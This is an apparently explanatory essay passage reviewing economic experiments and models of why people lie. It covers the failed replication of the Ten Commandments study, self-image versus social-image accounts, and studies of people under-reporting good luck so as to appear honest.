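Mazar, Amir and Ariely tested this with 229 people, who had four minutes to search 20 grids of numbers for pairs that add up to exactly 10. Beforehand, some tried to write down the Ten Commandments, while others listed ten books they had read in high school. Half the participants then tore out the page of grids, kept it and reported their own score, so nobody could check it. The others handed the page in. Two randomly chosen participants would receive $10 for each grid they solved.

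Verschuere, Meijer and colleagues (2018), in *Registered Replication Report on Mazar, Amir, and Ariely (2008)*, repeated the experiment in 25 laboratories with 5,786 students. Their main analysis covers 4,674 students in 19 of the laboratories:

| Average number of grids | Original | Replication |
|---|---|---|
| Listed books, could cheat | 4.22 | 3.35 |
| Recalled commandments, could cheat | 2.77 | 3.55 |
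| Listed books, handed in the page | 3.06 | 3.24 |
| Recalled commandments, handed in the page | 3.12 | 3.20 |

In the original experiment, people who had listed books seem to have added about one grid to their scores, and people who had recalled the commandments added none. The replication found no such benefit. Verschuere and colleagues estimate that people who recalled the commandments reported 0.11 more grids than people who listed books, with a plausible range from 0.09 fewer to 0.31 more, after weighting the laboratories by their precision. None of the 25 laboratories found a statistically significant reduction, and the reminder did not work better where students were more religious.

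The replication is a weaker test of the theory than its size suggests, because there was little cheating to prevent. Students who had listed books reported only 0.15 more grids when they could cheat than when they could not, which could easily be chance. They also had little reason to cheat, since only two of more than 200 people won and each falsely reported grid was therefore worth less than 10 cents on average.

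The original researchers had compared the scores reported by participants who could cheat with the scores experimenters verified for everyone else. With the same comparison, Verschuere and colleagues did find signs of cheating, but the gap was 0.83 grids after the commandments and 0.56 after the books. Some of the gap may come from students who solved a grid and forgot to circle the numbers.

According to Retraction Watch's *Procrastination study by Duke's Dan Ariely retracted*, the 2008 paper received an expression of concern in 2024 about "the replicability of the results". Mazar (2020), in *When We're Wrong, It's Our Responsibility as Scientists to Say So*, describes how a team tried to reproduce its own 2012 paper on a related idea for getting people to report their income more honestly, and ended up refuting it. The journal later retracted that paper over concerns about fabricated data.

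These failures remove the most famous evidence that a moral reminder reduces cheating. They are weaker evidence about whether people care what they think of themselves, since a list of commandments may not remind students of their own standards.

### A liar who remembers the roll

Explaining smaller lies by self-image also raises a logical problem. A smaller lie is more believable only to an audience that doesn't know what the die showed. The liar knows, just as an experimenter who recorded the outcome would, so a plausible lie is no more convincing to them than an implausible one.

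Abeler and colleagues therefore treat self-image as part of the direct lying cost, *t*. Gneezy, Kajackaite and Sobel allow for a mixture, in which people care partly about what others think and partly about what they think of themselves. Suppose a share *s* of the image weight *α* rests on other people's beliefs and the remainder on one's own. Someone who sees state *i* then gains by falsely reporting *j* only if

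*v<sub>j</sub>* − *v<sub>i</sub>* > *t* + (1 − *s*)*α* + *sα*(*ρ<sub>i</sub>* − *ρ<sub>j</sub>*).

The middle term doesn't depend on the audience, the odds or the report, so it has the same effect as a higher direct lying cost, *t*. For example, someone with a direct lying cost of one franc and an image weight of five francs, 60 percent of it on other people, will behave the same as someone with a direct lying cost of three francs, an image weight of three francs and no interest in self-image.

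If self-image is part of *t*, the experiments that reject a direct lying cost as the only motive also reject self-image as the only motive. People lied more when the high outcome was more likely and less when the experimenter could see the truth, and neither change affects what liars know about themselves. But both models that survived Abeler and colleagues' tests still require *t*, and the reports can't show where it comes from. Khalmetski and Sliwka estimated an average lying cost of about 2.4 francs for Zurich. That cost could come entirely from self-image, but it could also come from a moral rule or a habit learned from parents.

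Economists do not use the terms consistently. In *Honesty and Moral Behavior in Economic Games*, Huck, Kajackaite and Szech (2021) call the intrinsic cost of lying a self-image cost, but in the same sentence they list not wanting to see oneself as a liar as an image concern.

### What people forget about themselves

One way around the problem is to suppose that people forget. A year later, someone may remember coming home with five francs but not what the die showed. If they then wonder whether they were honest, they know no more than an outside audience and can only judge by how often people who claim a 5 are telling the truth.

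The chance of remembering the roll then plays the same role as the chance that an experimenter discovers the truth. Someone who is certain to remember loses the full *α* by lying, while someone certain to forget loses only *α*(1 − *ρ<sub>j</sub>*). Forgetting also hurts honest people, because they may later doubt that they really rolled a high number.

Self-image can work like social image, and lead to partial lies in the same way, if people forget what they rolled and later judge their honesty by what they reported. This is hard to believe of a die-roll experiment, where participants collect their money minutes after seeing the number. When choosing what to report, they would have to care what they will conclude long afterwards about their honesty over a few francs.

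*Willpower and personal rules* (Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole, 2004) assumes that people recall their past motives and feelings imperfectly, and so judge themselves by what they did. Someone who breaks a diet remembers the cake better than the strength of the craving, and takes the lapse as a sign of weak will, which makes another lapse more likely. *Identity, Morals, and Taboos* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2011) extends the idea to moral behavior. In this model, people care about who they are, infer their values from their past choices, and treat good behavior as an investment in their identity. Some refuse even to consider putting a price on certain things, because doing so could weaken their belief that those things are priceless.

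On this view, a liar can remember the roll but gradually forget how much the lie hurt. Suppose that lying costs are spread evenly from 0 to 10 francs, and that people who roll a 0 either admit it or claim a 5. Without any concern for self-image, those with a cost below 5 lie. Now suppose that each extra franc in a person's later estimate of their own lying cost is worth 0.4 francs to them. Only people with a cost below 3 now lie, and they will later estimate their cost at 1.5 on average, while those who tell the truth will estimate theirs at 6.5. The difference of 5 is worth two francs, which is just enough to deter people with costs between 3 and 5 from lying.

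The same two francs would stop anyone from turning a 3 into a 5, since that lie gains only two francs. In this example, learning about oneself has the same effect as adding two francs to everyone's *t*. It works like the fear of being thought to lie easily, except that liars are judging themselves and know what they rolled, so a more believable lie does nothing for their self-image.

People may value a good opinion of themselves simply because it is pleasant. But Bénabou and Tirole's earlier paper suggests that it can also be useful, because people who believe in their self-control exercise more of it. In that case, self-image is a kind of dynamic reputation. The person's later self is the audience that acts on it, so even a game played only once with other people can have later consequences through self-image.

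### An imaginary onlooker

Dufwenberg and Dufwenberg suggest another reply, which doesn't require forgetting. People may care about what an observer would infer from their report, even if nobody is watching. The imagined observer sees only the report, so the model works as it would with a real audience. They propose this as one way to make self-concept maintenance precise, with people basing their opinion of themselves on the impression their behavior would give rather than on whether they cheated.

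This would explain why the sealed envelopes in Zurich made no difference, since an envelope can't hide anything from an onlooker in a person's own head. That onlooker could plausibly come from upbringing. Citing Akerlof's work on the subject, Dufwenberg and Dufwenberg note that parents may find it easier to raise a child who behaves as if watched than to keep watching.

But if people judged themselves as the onlooker does, someone who rolled a 5 and said so would feel as ashamed as someone who rolled a 0 and claimed a 5, despite knowing that they told the truth. It is much harder to imagine feeling dishonest about a lucky roll when alone than feeling awkward about it in front of other people.

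If people always behave as if someone can see their report, it should also not matter whether they report to a live person or a recording. Yet the students in Zurich who reported by telephone were much more honest with a live person. A supporter of the imagined onlooker could answer that a real listener makes the onlooker more vivid. That may be true, but then other people's opinions explain at least some of the honesty.

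### Watching yourself and being watched

In *The influence of self and social image concerns on lying*, Bašić and Quercia (2022) tried to strengthen each concern separately. Their two experiments involved 991 people, mostly students at the University of Bonn.

The two economists sought to make people more aware of themselves rather than remind them of any particular moral rule. Psychologists have long done this with mirrors, on the theory that self-aware people compare their behavior more closely with their own standards. In a 1979 study, for example, children committed fewer minor transgressions when they were in front of a mirror.

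In the first experiment, 531 people rolled a die in a plastic cup that only they could see into, and earned the number they reported minus one, in euros. A video played on each person's screen throughout. In the self-image treatment, it showed a live picture of their own face, which nobody else could see. In the social-image treatment, it showed the face of one of 154 other participants, who could see the reporter's face and screen but not the die. The control group watched a silent recording of a well-known German news presenter, so that everyone had a face to look at and the same distraction.

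The observers only watched, and they left the laboratory first. Just one reporter knew their observer. The observers could not catch anyone lying, so this experiment resembles everyday deception more closely than one in which the researcher records the truth.

The second experiment involved 306 people, who took part by video call. Each participant rolled a virtual die on a phone or tablet, out of the experimenter's sight, typed the result into the chat and earned half the reported number in euros. The experimenter watched every participant for the whole call. In one treatment, participants saw mainly themselves on the screen, and in the other they saw mainly the experimenter. Both treatments therefore had a participant and an experimenter present, and the experimenter learned the same things in each.

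The table gives the results of both experiments. An honest group would report 3.5 on average, or 0 on the standardized scale.

| Main picture on the screen | People | Average number reported | Standardized report |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment: news presenter | 188 | 4.70 | 0.48 |
| First experiment: own face | 189 | 4.62 | 0.45 |
| First experiment: another participant, watching | 154 | 4.34 | 0.34 |
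| Second experiment: own face | 155 | 4.40 | 0.36 |
| Second experiment: experimenter | 151 | 3.99 | 0.20 |

In the first experiment, being watched lowered the average report by about 0.23 standard deviations (p = 0.038), almost a third of the overreporting in the control group. Seeing one's own face lowered it by about 0.05 standard deviations, which could easily be chance (p = 0.63). In the second experiment, the average report was about a quarter of a standard deviation lower when people saw the experimenter than when they saw themselves (p = 0.021).

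The first result is not very secure. Its p-value rose to 0.059 when Bašić and Quercia controlled for age, gender and personality, and they found no statistically significant difference in the overall distribution of reports. The second experiment matters partly because it found a similar effect in new participants. Its result became slightly stronger when they controlled for other differences.

In the 2020 version of the paper, Bašić and Quercia compare the effect of being watched with the effects others found when the experimenter could see the true outcome, which they put at 0.76 standard deviations in Abeler and colleagues' experiment and 0.28 in Gneezy, Kajackaite and Sobel's. They conclude that it matters a great deal whether the truth is private. But the 0.28 barely differs from their own estimate for being watched, and the 0.76 comes from a comparison that also replaced a draw by hand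 with a computer draw.

### Do people know that a high report looks suspicious?

An observer who can't see the die can affect only people who expect a high report to arouse suspicion. Bašić and Quercia therefore surveyed 100 other students outside the university library and canteen. They described the task and asked, for each number, how likely it was that someone who reported it was lying. The average answer rose steadily from 6 percent for the lowest number to 55 percent for the highest.

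That puts *ρ* for the best-paid report at 0.45, close to the upper limit of 0.48 from the Zurich data. The students seem to have judged the task more accurately than the newcomers in Zurich, whose guesses implied that about 59 percent of the top reports were honest.

The researchers asked people who had not taken part, because someone who has just claimed the top number has a motive to believe that the claim looks innocent.

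### How much does the null result count against self-image?

Bašić and Quercia checked whether the camera had made people more self-aware. Some participants completed 30 unfinished sentences, such as "I think...", and two assistants judged whether each answer was about the writer. People who had seen their own faces wrote about themselves in 46 percent of their answers, compared with 43 percent in the control group. The difference is statistically significant, but it is about one sentence in 30. The camera's effect may have been too weak to change how people reported.

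The experiment was also too small to rule out a useful effect. Given the margin of error, seeing one's own face could have lowered the average report by as much as 0.37, slightly more than being watched did. An experiment would need about 310 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect as large as that of being watched. The first experiment also does not establish that being watched works better than watching oneself, because the average reports in those two treatments differ by 0.28, with a margin of error of about 0.33.

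The second experiment directly compares seeing the experimenter's face with seeing one's own, but has no neutral picture, so the experimenter's face may have made people more honest, or their own faces may have made them less so. The experimenter knew the same amount about participants in both conditions, but participants knew less about the experimenter when they saw mainly themselves, because the experimenter's camera was off. A visible person can smile or frown, and is harder to forget. On a video call, people's own picture also shows them what the other person sees, so it may remind them of their audience as well as themselves.

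Bašić and Quercia suggest that lying about a die may do little harm to self-image because the only victim is a researcher. When more was at stake for someone else, the same kind of camera made people more generous and less willing to give another person an electric shock for money. Reports did not move towards both extremes, which counts against another explanation, that self-awareness made some people lie less but made others lie more because their private standard is to look after themselves.

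If a liar feels worse at the moment of lying because they are conscious of themselves, the camera should have increased *t*, so the null result is modest evidence against that account of self-image. It provides almost no evidence about the memory-based theories, because a live picture that nobody records doesn't change what a person will remember later or what they will infer from it.

### Telling self-image from social image

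The table shows how people should react to three changes, depending on whose opinion they care about:

| Motive | What the judge knows | A high outcome becomes likelier | The experimenter can see the truth | The person keeps a private note of the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-image as part of *t* | Roll and report | No change | No change | No change |
| A later self who forgets the roll | Report | More lying | No change | Less lying |
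| A later self who forgets the motive | Roll and report | No change | No change | No change |
| An imaginary onlooker | Report | More lying | No change | No change |
| Social image | Report | More lying | Less lying | No change |

Changing the odds therefore can't distinguish social image from self-image, because a forgetful self and an imaginary onlooker would both react to the change. Letting the experimenter see the truth is a better test. People lied less in that case, and no form of self-image in the table predicts that, unless the imaginary onlooker learns whatever the experimenter learns. Together with the greater honesty towards live listeners and visible observers, this is good evidence that people care about more than their own opinion of themselves.

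It is much harder to show the reverse, that self-image matters apart from a plain dislike of lying. The most suggestive evidence comes from *Justified ethicality* (2011), by Shaul Shalvi and three co-authors, who asked some people to roll a die several times although only the first roll counted. As Bašić and Quercia describe it, people lied more when they had more rolls, perhaps because they felt that a 6 on the third roll partly excused claiming one on the first. Extra rolls would not change a dislike of lying that depended only on the first roll and the report. An audience that expected more lying would also be more suspicious, which should discourage people from lying. But participants may have thought that other people would accept the excuse too.

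The private note in the last column would test the forgetful self more directly. Half of the participants would write down their true roll and take it home in a sealed envelope that nobody else would see. If people lie partly because they expect to forget, those with the envelope should lie less. The experiment could not detect whether people who remember everything are their own audience, because the note would add nothing to what they remember.

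## Do people lie in order to look honest?

Caring about what other people think usually makes a person more honest, but it can also lead to lies. Suppose the tourist's car really needs new brake pads, new discs and a new exhaust. A mechanic who expects the tourist to suspect a scam might mention only the pads, and give up honest work to avoid looking like a cheat. In the die-roll task, the equivalent is to roll a 5 and report a 4. This is a downward lie, because it pays less than the truth.

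### When is it worth denying good luck?

Someone whose true outcome is the best-paid one, *N*, does better by reporting *N* − 1 if

*α*(*ρ*<sub>*N*−1</sub> − *ρ<sub>N</sub>*) > (*v<sub>N</sub>* − *v*<sub>*N*−1</sub>) + *t*.

The left side is the improvement in image from making a more believable claim, and the right side is the lost pay plus the direct cost of lying.

Suppose the audience believes a report of 4 with a probability of 0.8 and a report of 5 with a probability of 0.5, and *t* is two francs. Reporting a 4 after rolling a 5 then improves the person's image by 0.3*α* and costs three francs, so only someone with an *α* above 10 francs would do it. For someone who rolled a 0 and has already decided to lie, *t* is the same whether they report a 4 or a 5. Choosing the 4 costs them only one franc, so an *α* above 3.3 francs is enough. A concern for image can therefore produce many partial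 lies and hardly any downward ones.

Gneezy, Kajackaite and Sobel's model and Khalmetski and Sliwka's both rule out downward lies. With the same *α* for everyone, the better image from reporting a 4 is worth only the franc it costs, so nothing is left to offset *t*.

Abeler and colleagues let *α* vary between people, so those who care a great deal about their image may avoid the top report even when it is true. In their calibrated example, with *t* at 3, the audience believes a report of 6 with a probability of about 0.63, a 5 with about 0.85, and a 4 with certainty, because no liar claims a 4. Someone who drew a 6 would need an *α* of about 18 to prefer reporting a 5 to telling the truth, but only about 13.5 to prefer reporting a 4, so anyone who lied downward from a 6 would choose the 4. Nobody in the example has an *α* above 12, so nobody lies downward.

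Dufwenberg and Dufwenberg leave out the direct lying cost, so a downward lie costs only money. In one equilibrium with *θ* at 3, three-quarters of people report a 0. Of the people who rolled any given higher number, 80 percent report a 0, while people who rolled a 0 claim each of the other numbers 10 percent of the time. The shame of each higher report exactly offsets the extra money it brings, so people who rolled a 5 do just as well by reporting a 0.

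Dufwenberg and Dufwenberg accept that this may seem "esoteric or even anomalous". Like their preferred equilibrium, it would break down if people disliked lying even slightly. Their equilibrium in which everyone reports a 0 can hold even when people dislike lying more strongly. With *θ* at 3, a report of 5 would bring five francs but 15 francs' worth of shame, so people who rolled a 5 would report a 0 unless their direct lying cost was more than 10 francs. But no group in an ordinary die-roll experiment behaves like this.

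### How downward lies stay hidden

In the earlier example of 600 people, there were 110 more reports of 5 than expected by chance. The same excess could arise if 110 people falsely claimed a 5, or if 130 did and 20 people who rolled a 5 denied it.

If some people who roll a 5 do deny it, more people lie than the usual estimates suggest. Some of the surplus 4s could also come from them, rather than from people who rolled a low number and exaggerated cautiously.

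Recording the true outcome would expose a downward lie, but it also removes the reason to tell one. When the audience can see that the outcome was a 5, reporting a 5 looks perfectly honest, while reporting a 4 costs money and makes the person a known liar. Abeler and colleagues found no downward lies when a computer had recorded the draw, but the image model also predicts none in that case, so this result doesn't count against it. The best test is one in which the researchers know the true outcome and the participants think nobody does.

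When the true outcomes aren't recorded, researchers can detect downward lies only if they are common enough to push high reports below the number expected by chance. Utikal and Fischbacher (*Disadvantageous lies in individual decisions*, 2013) found this pattern among nuns in a die-roll experiment, where none of the nuns reported either of the two best-paid numbers.

There were only twelve observations. If every report had been honest, the chance of seeing neither of the top two numbers would have been (2/3)^12, or about 1 in 130. Luck is therefore an unlikely explanation, though it is more plausible if the researchers would have found other odd patterns just as interesting. About four of the nuns should have rolled one of the top two numbers, so the finding depends on what roughly four people reported.

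The nuns' motive is also uncertain. *Disadvantageous lies* (Fischbacher and Utikal, 2011), an earlier version of the paper, attributes such lies to a wish to appear honest. The published version also suggests that people may be protecting their opinion of themselves. A nun might also not want the money, or might think that taking a lot of it looks greedy. Since nuns live together, a nun's reputation could also matter later if the others learned what she had claimed.

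### Too lucky to be believed

Choshen-Hillel, Shaw and Caruso (2020), in *Lying to appear honest*, tested whether people report a worse result than they got when the truth is so favorable that they might expect not to be believed. Four of their studies used imagined situations, and three used a paid game of chance. In two others, observers did suspect people who reported extreme luck.

The table shows some of the results:

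| Situation | True outcome | Share who reported less |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined legal bill | 90 hours, the top of the estimate | 18% |
| Imagined mileage claim | 400 miles, the most the employer would pay for | 12% |
| Paid game | A win every time | 24% |
| Paid game | Ordinary luck | 4% |

In a survey, 115 Israeli lawyers imagined telling a client that a case would take between 60 and 90 hours, and then working either 60 or 90. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Hebrew U. study reveals people tell lies to avoid appearing dishonest*, 17 percent of those who imagined working 60 hours would have inflated the bill, and 18 percent of those who imagined working 90 would have reduced it. The lawyers were about as willing to lie against their own interest as in favor of it.

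In the mileage study, about 200 Americans imagined driving for work, normally between 280 and 320 miles a month. Those who imagined driving 400 miles claimed 384 on average (Medical Xpress, 2020), and another study with 544 people in the United Kingdom gave similar results. If everyone else in the group claimed 400, the 12 percent who underreported must have left out about 130 miles each, on average. Their claims would then be slightly below a normal month's mileage, which is lower than they needed to be believable, so a few people may have misunderstood the question.

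These answers involve imaginary money, which people may be readier to give up than real money. The situations are also not one-shot. A client who suspects padding may refuse to pay or find another lawyer, and an employer may check next month's mileage more carefully. Someone who cared only about future income could therefore underreport in both cases.

The paid game is better evidence. Medical Xpress describes a version in which 149 students at an Israeli university rolled dice and tossed coins on a computer in private, then reported their wins to a researcher for about 15 cents each. The researchers had rigged the program so that half the students won every time. Since the computer determined the results, the researchers could tell who underreported, but the students had reason to think that only they knew their results.

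Among perfect scorers, 24 percent underreported their scores, compared with 4 percent of the others. The difference is 20 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 11 points. Careless counting could explain the 4 percent, but probably not the 24 percent.

An honest report looks especially suspicious when the score is perfect. Suppose 1,024 people each toss ten coins. On average, one person gets ten heads and 45 get eight. If ten people falsely claim ten heads and another ten falsely claim eight, only one in 11 claims of ten heads is honest, compared with 45 of 55 claims of eight. A person with a perfect score who reports eight therefore raises the audience's belief that the report is honest from 0.09 to 0.82 and gives up only 30 cents. With a direct lying cost of $1, this is worthwhile for anyone with an *α* above about $1.80. In the earlier die-roll example, reporting a 4 instead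 of a 5 raised the audience's belief by only 0.3.

Choshen-Hillel told Inverse that people weigh the social harm of telling the truth against the money, and that they would be more truthful if they expected others to believe them. She also accepted that some people might underreport out of modesty or to avoid a backlash from their peers. A student who wins every time may suspect a fault in the program and feel uncomfortable taking the full amount. Repeating the game with students who know that the researcher can see their scores would help tell these explanations apart. Anyone worried about looking dishonest should then report a perfect score, but a modest or uncomfortable student might still claim less.

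### A small lie to cover a large one

In a different paper called *Lying to appear honest*, Barron (2019) tested whether people would give up a little money on one report to make a more profitable one look honest. In his Berlin experiment, 100 people rolled a red die and a blue die together. Before rolling, each person privately chose one die to pay €2 a point and the other to pay €0.10 a point. As in Zurich, a 6 counted as 0 points. Another 100 people reported only one die, at €2 a point.

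On the cheap die, 63 percent of participants reported a low number (0, 1 or 2), compared with the 50 percent expected by chance (p = 0.012). Half of the participants reported a high number on the expensive die and a low one on the cheap die. Barron concludes that people understated their rolls on the cheap die, giving up at most 50 cents, to make their reports on the expensive die more believable.

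The experiment was one-shot, since participants made both reports at the same time and played no further rounds. But nobody observed the rolls, so the downward lies are again inferred from the totals.

There is another explanation. Because people chose the expensive die in their heads, they could change their minds after seeing the numbers. Someone who rolled a 1 on the expensive die and a 4 on the cheap one would earn €2.40 by telling the truth, but €8.10 by deciding that the 4 was the expensive die after all. The table shows what would happen if everyone with one high and one low number did this whenever it paid, without changing either number:

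| Expensive die | Cheap die | If everyone were honest | If everyone swapped dice | Barron's participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | 25% | 50% | 50% |
| High | High | 25% | 25% | 26% |
| Low | Low | 25% | 25% | 13% |
| Low | High | 25% | 0% | 11% |

Swapping alone accounts almost exactly for the two most common results, but not for the other two. A mixture of swapping and ordinary exaggeration would account for all four. If 14 of the 25 people with a low expensive number and a high cheap one swapped dice, and 12 of the 25 with two low numbers raised only the expensive one, the shares would be 51, 25, 13 and 11 percent.

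A swap is technically a downward lie about the low-paying die, but its purpose is to earn €5.70, not to look honest. The person in the example could have earned another 30 cents by claiming two 4s. They may have thought that two high numbers would look suspicious, as Barron suggests, or found it easier to rearrange numbers they had really rolled than to invent one. People who rolled a die several times in Shalvi's experiment seem to have excused their lies in a similar way.

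Only 21 percent of people claimed a 5 on the expensive die, compared with 36 percent of those who reported a single die. This is harder to explain by swapping, because about 31 percent should have rolled a 5 on at least one of their two dice, and some of them apparently did not use it. The second report may have made people more careful about how they looked, but the difference between the two full distributions is not statistically significant (p = 0.087).

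Even if Barron's interpretation is right, the standard image models don't predict this behavior. At most 25 of the 50 reports of a high and a low number were honest, while up to 25 of the 26 reports of two high numbers could have been. An audience that knew these figures would trust a report of two high numbers far more than a mixed one. Anyone who falsely reported a low number on the lower-paying die could have earned more money and looked more honest by reporting a high one.

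Barron suggests that people may find two high numbers suspicious however common they are, or may wrongly expect most other people to claim them. Paying participants to guess what others reported would help distinguish these explanations. He also considers moral licensing, the idea that a good deed makes people feel entitled to a bad one. That could explain why people tell the truth about the lower-paying die, but not why they report less than they rolled. The experimenter could make swapping harder to excuse by announcing which color is the higher-paying die.

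People can also give up money to look honest without lying downward. *Honest Lies*, a study of a two-stage prediction game, paid participants for predicting die rolls that they would later report themselves. Under the payment formula, people normally do best by stating what they really expect, but someone who planned to lie could do better by making a confident prediction and then reporting a matching roll. Participants lied about their rolls, yet 95 percent gave up money by not biasing their predictions as much as they could have. They may have wanted to avoid an obviously rigged prediction, though some may not have noticed the opportunity or may have decided to lie only after rolling.

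### Wanting to look good

A person may also lie to seem strong, clever or likable, which is different from wanting to look honest. Suppose someone can lift 40 kilograms but claims 50. Listeners would have believed a claim of 40, but they allow for some boasting and guess 46. The lie makes the speaker look stronger but less honest, so someone who cared only about looking honest would say 40.

*Lying for Image* (Barron, Kajackaite and Saccardo, 2023) reports three laboratory and online experiments on lies of this kind. Participants could misstate their physical strength, their tastes in things such as colors, seasons and food, or their favorite American president. Concern for their image made people lie more even when lying earned them nothing, and it made them more truthful when a lie paid but would make them look bad.

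In the supplement to a later version, *Image Motives Drive Lying Behavior Independent of Financial Incentives* (2025), Democrats' average score was 102.13 in the control group and 96.32 when the task was framed around Republican identity (p = 0.041). These Democrats seem to have changed their answers to avoid looking like Republicans, which is a separate matter from whether anyone would think they were lying.

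In *Loss aversion in social image concerns*, participants saw a public ranking of their intelligence. They then moved up or down and could lie about their final rank, which was also public. Among people who cared about their image, those who had dropped lied more than those who had risen. They inflated their reports to look clever, just as people do for money in the die-roll task.

Some of the students who hid a perfect score may have wanted to look modest rather than honest. Nobody in Abeler and colleagues' recorded draw gave up money to look modest, but drawing the best of ten chips is less embarrassing than winning every round of a game.
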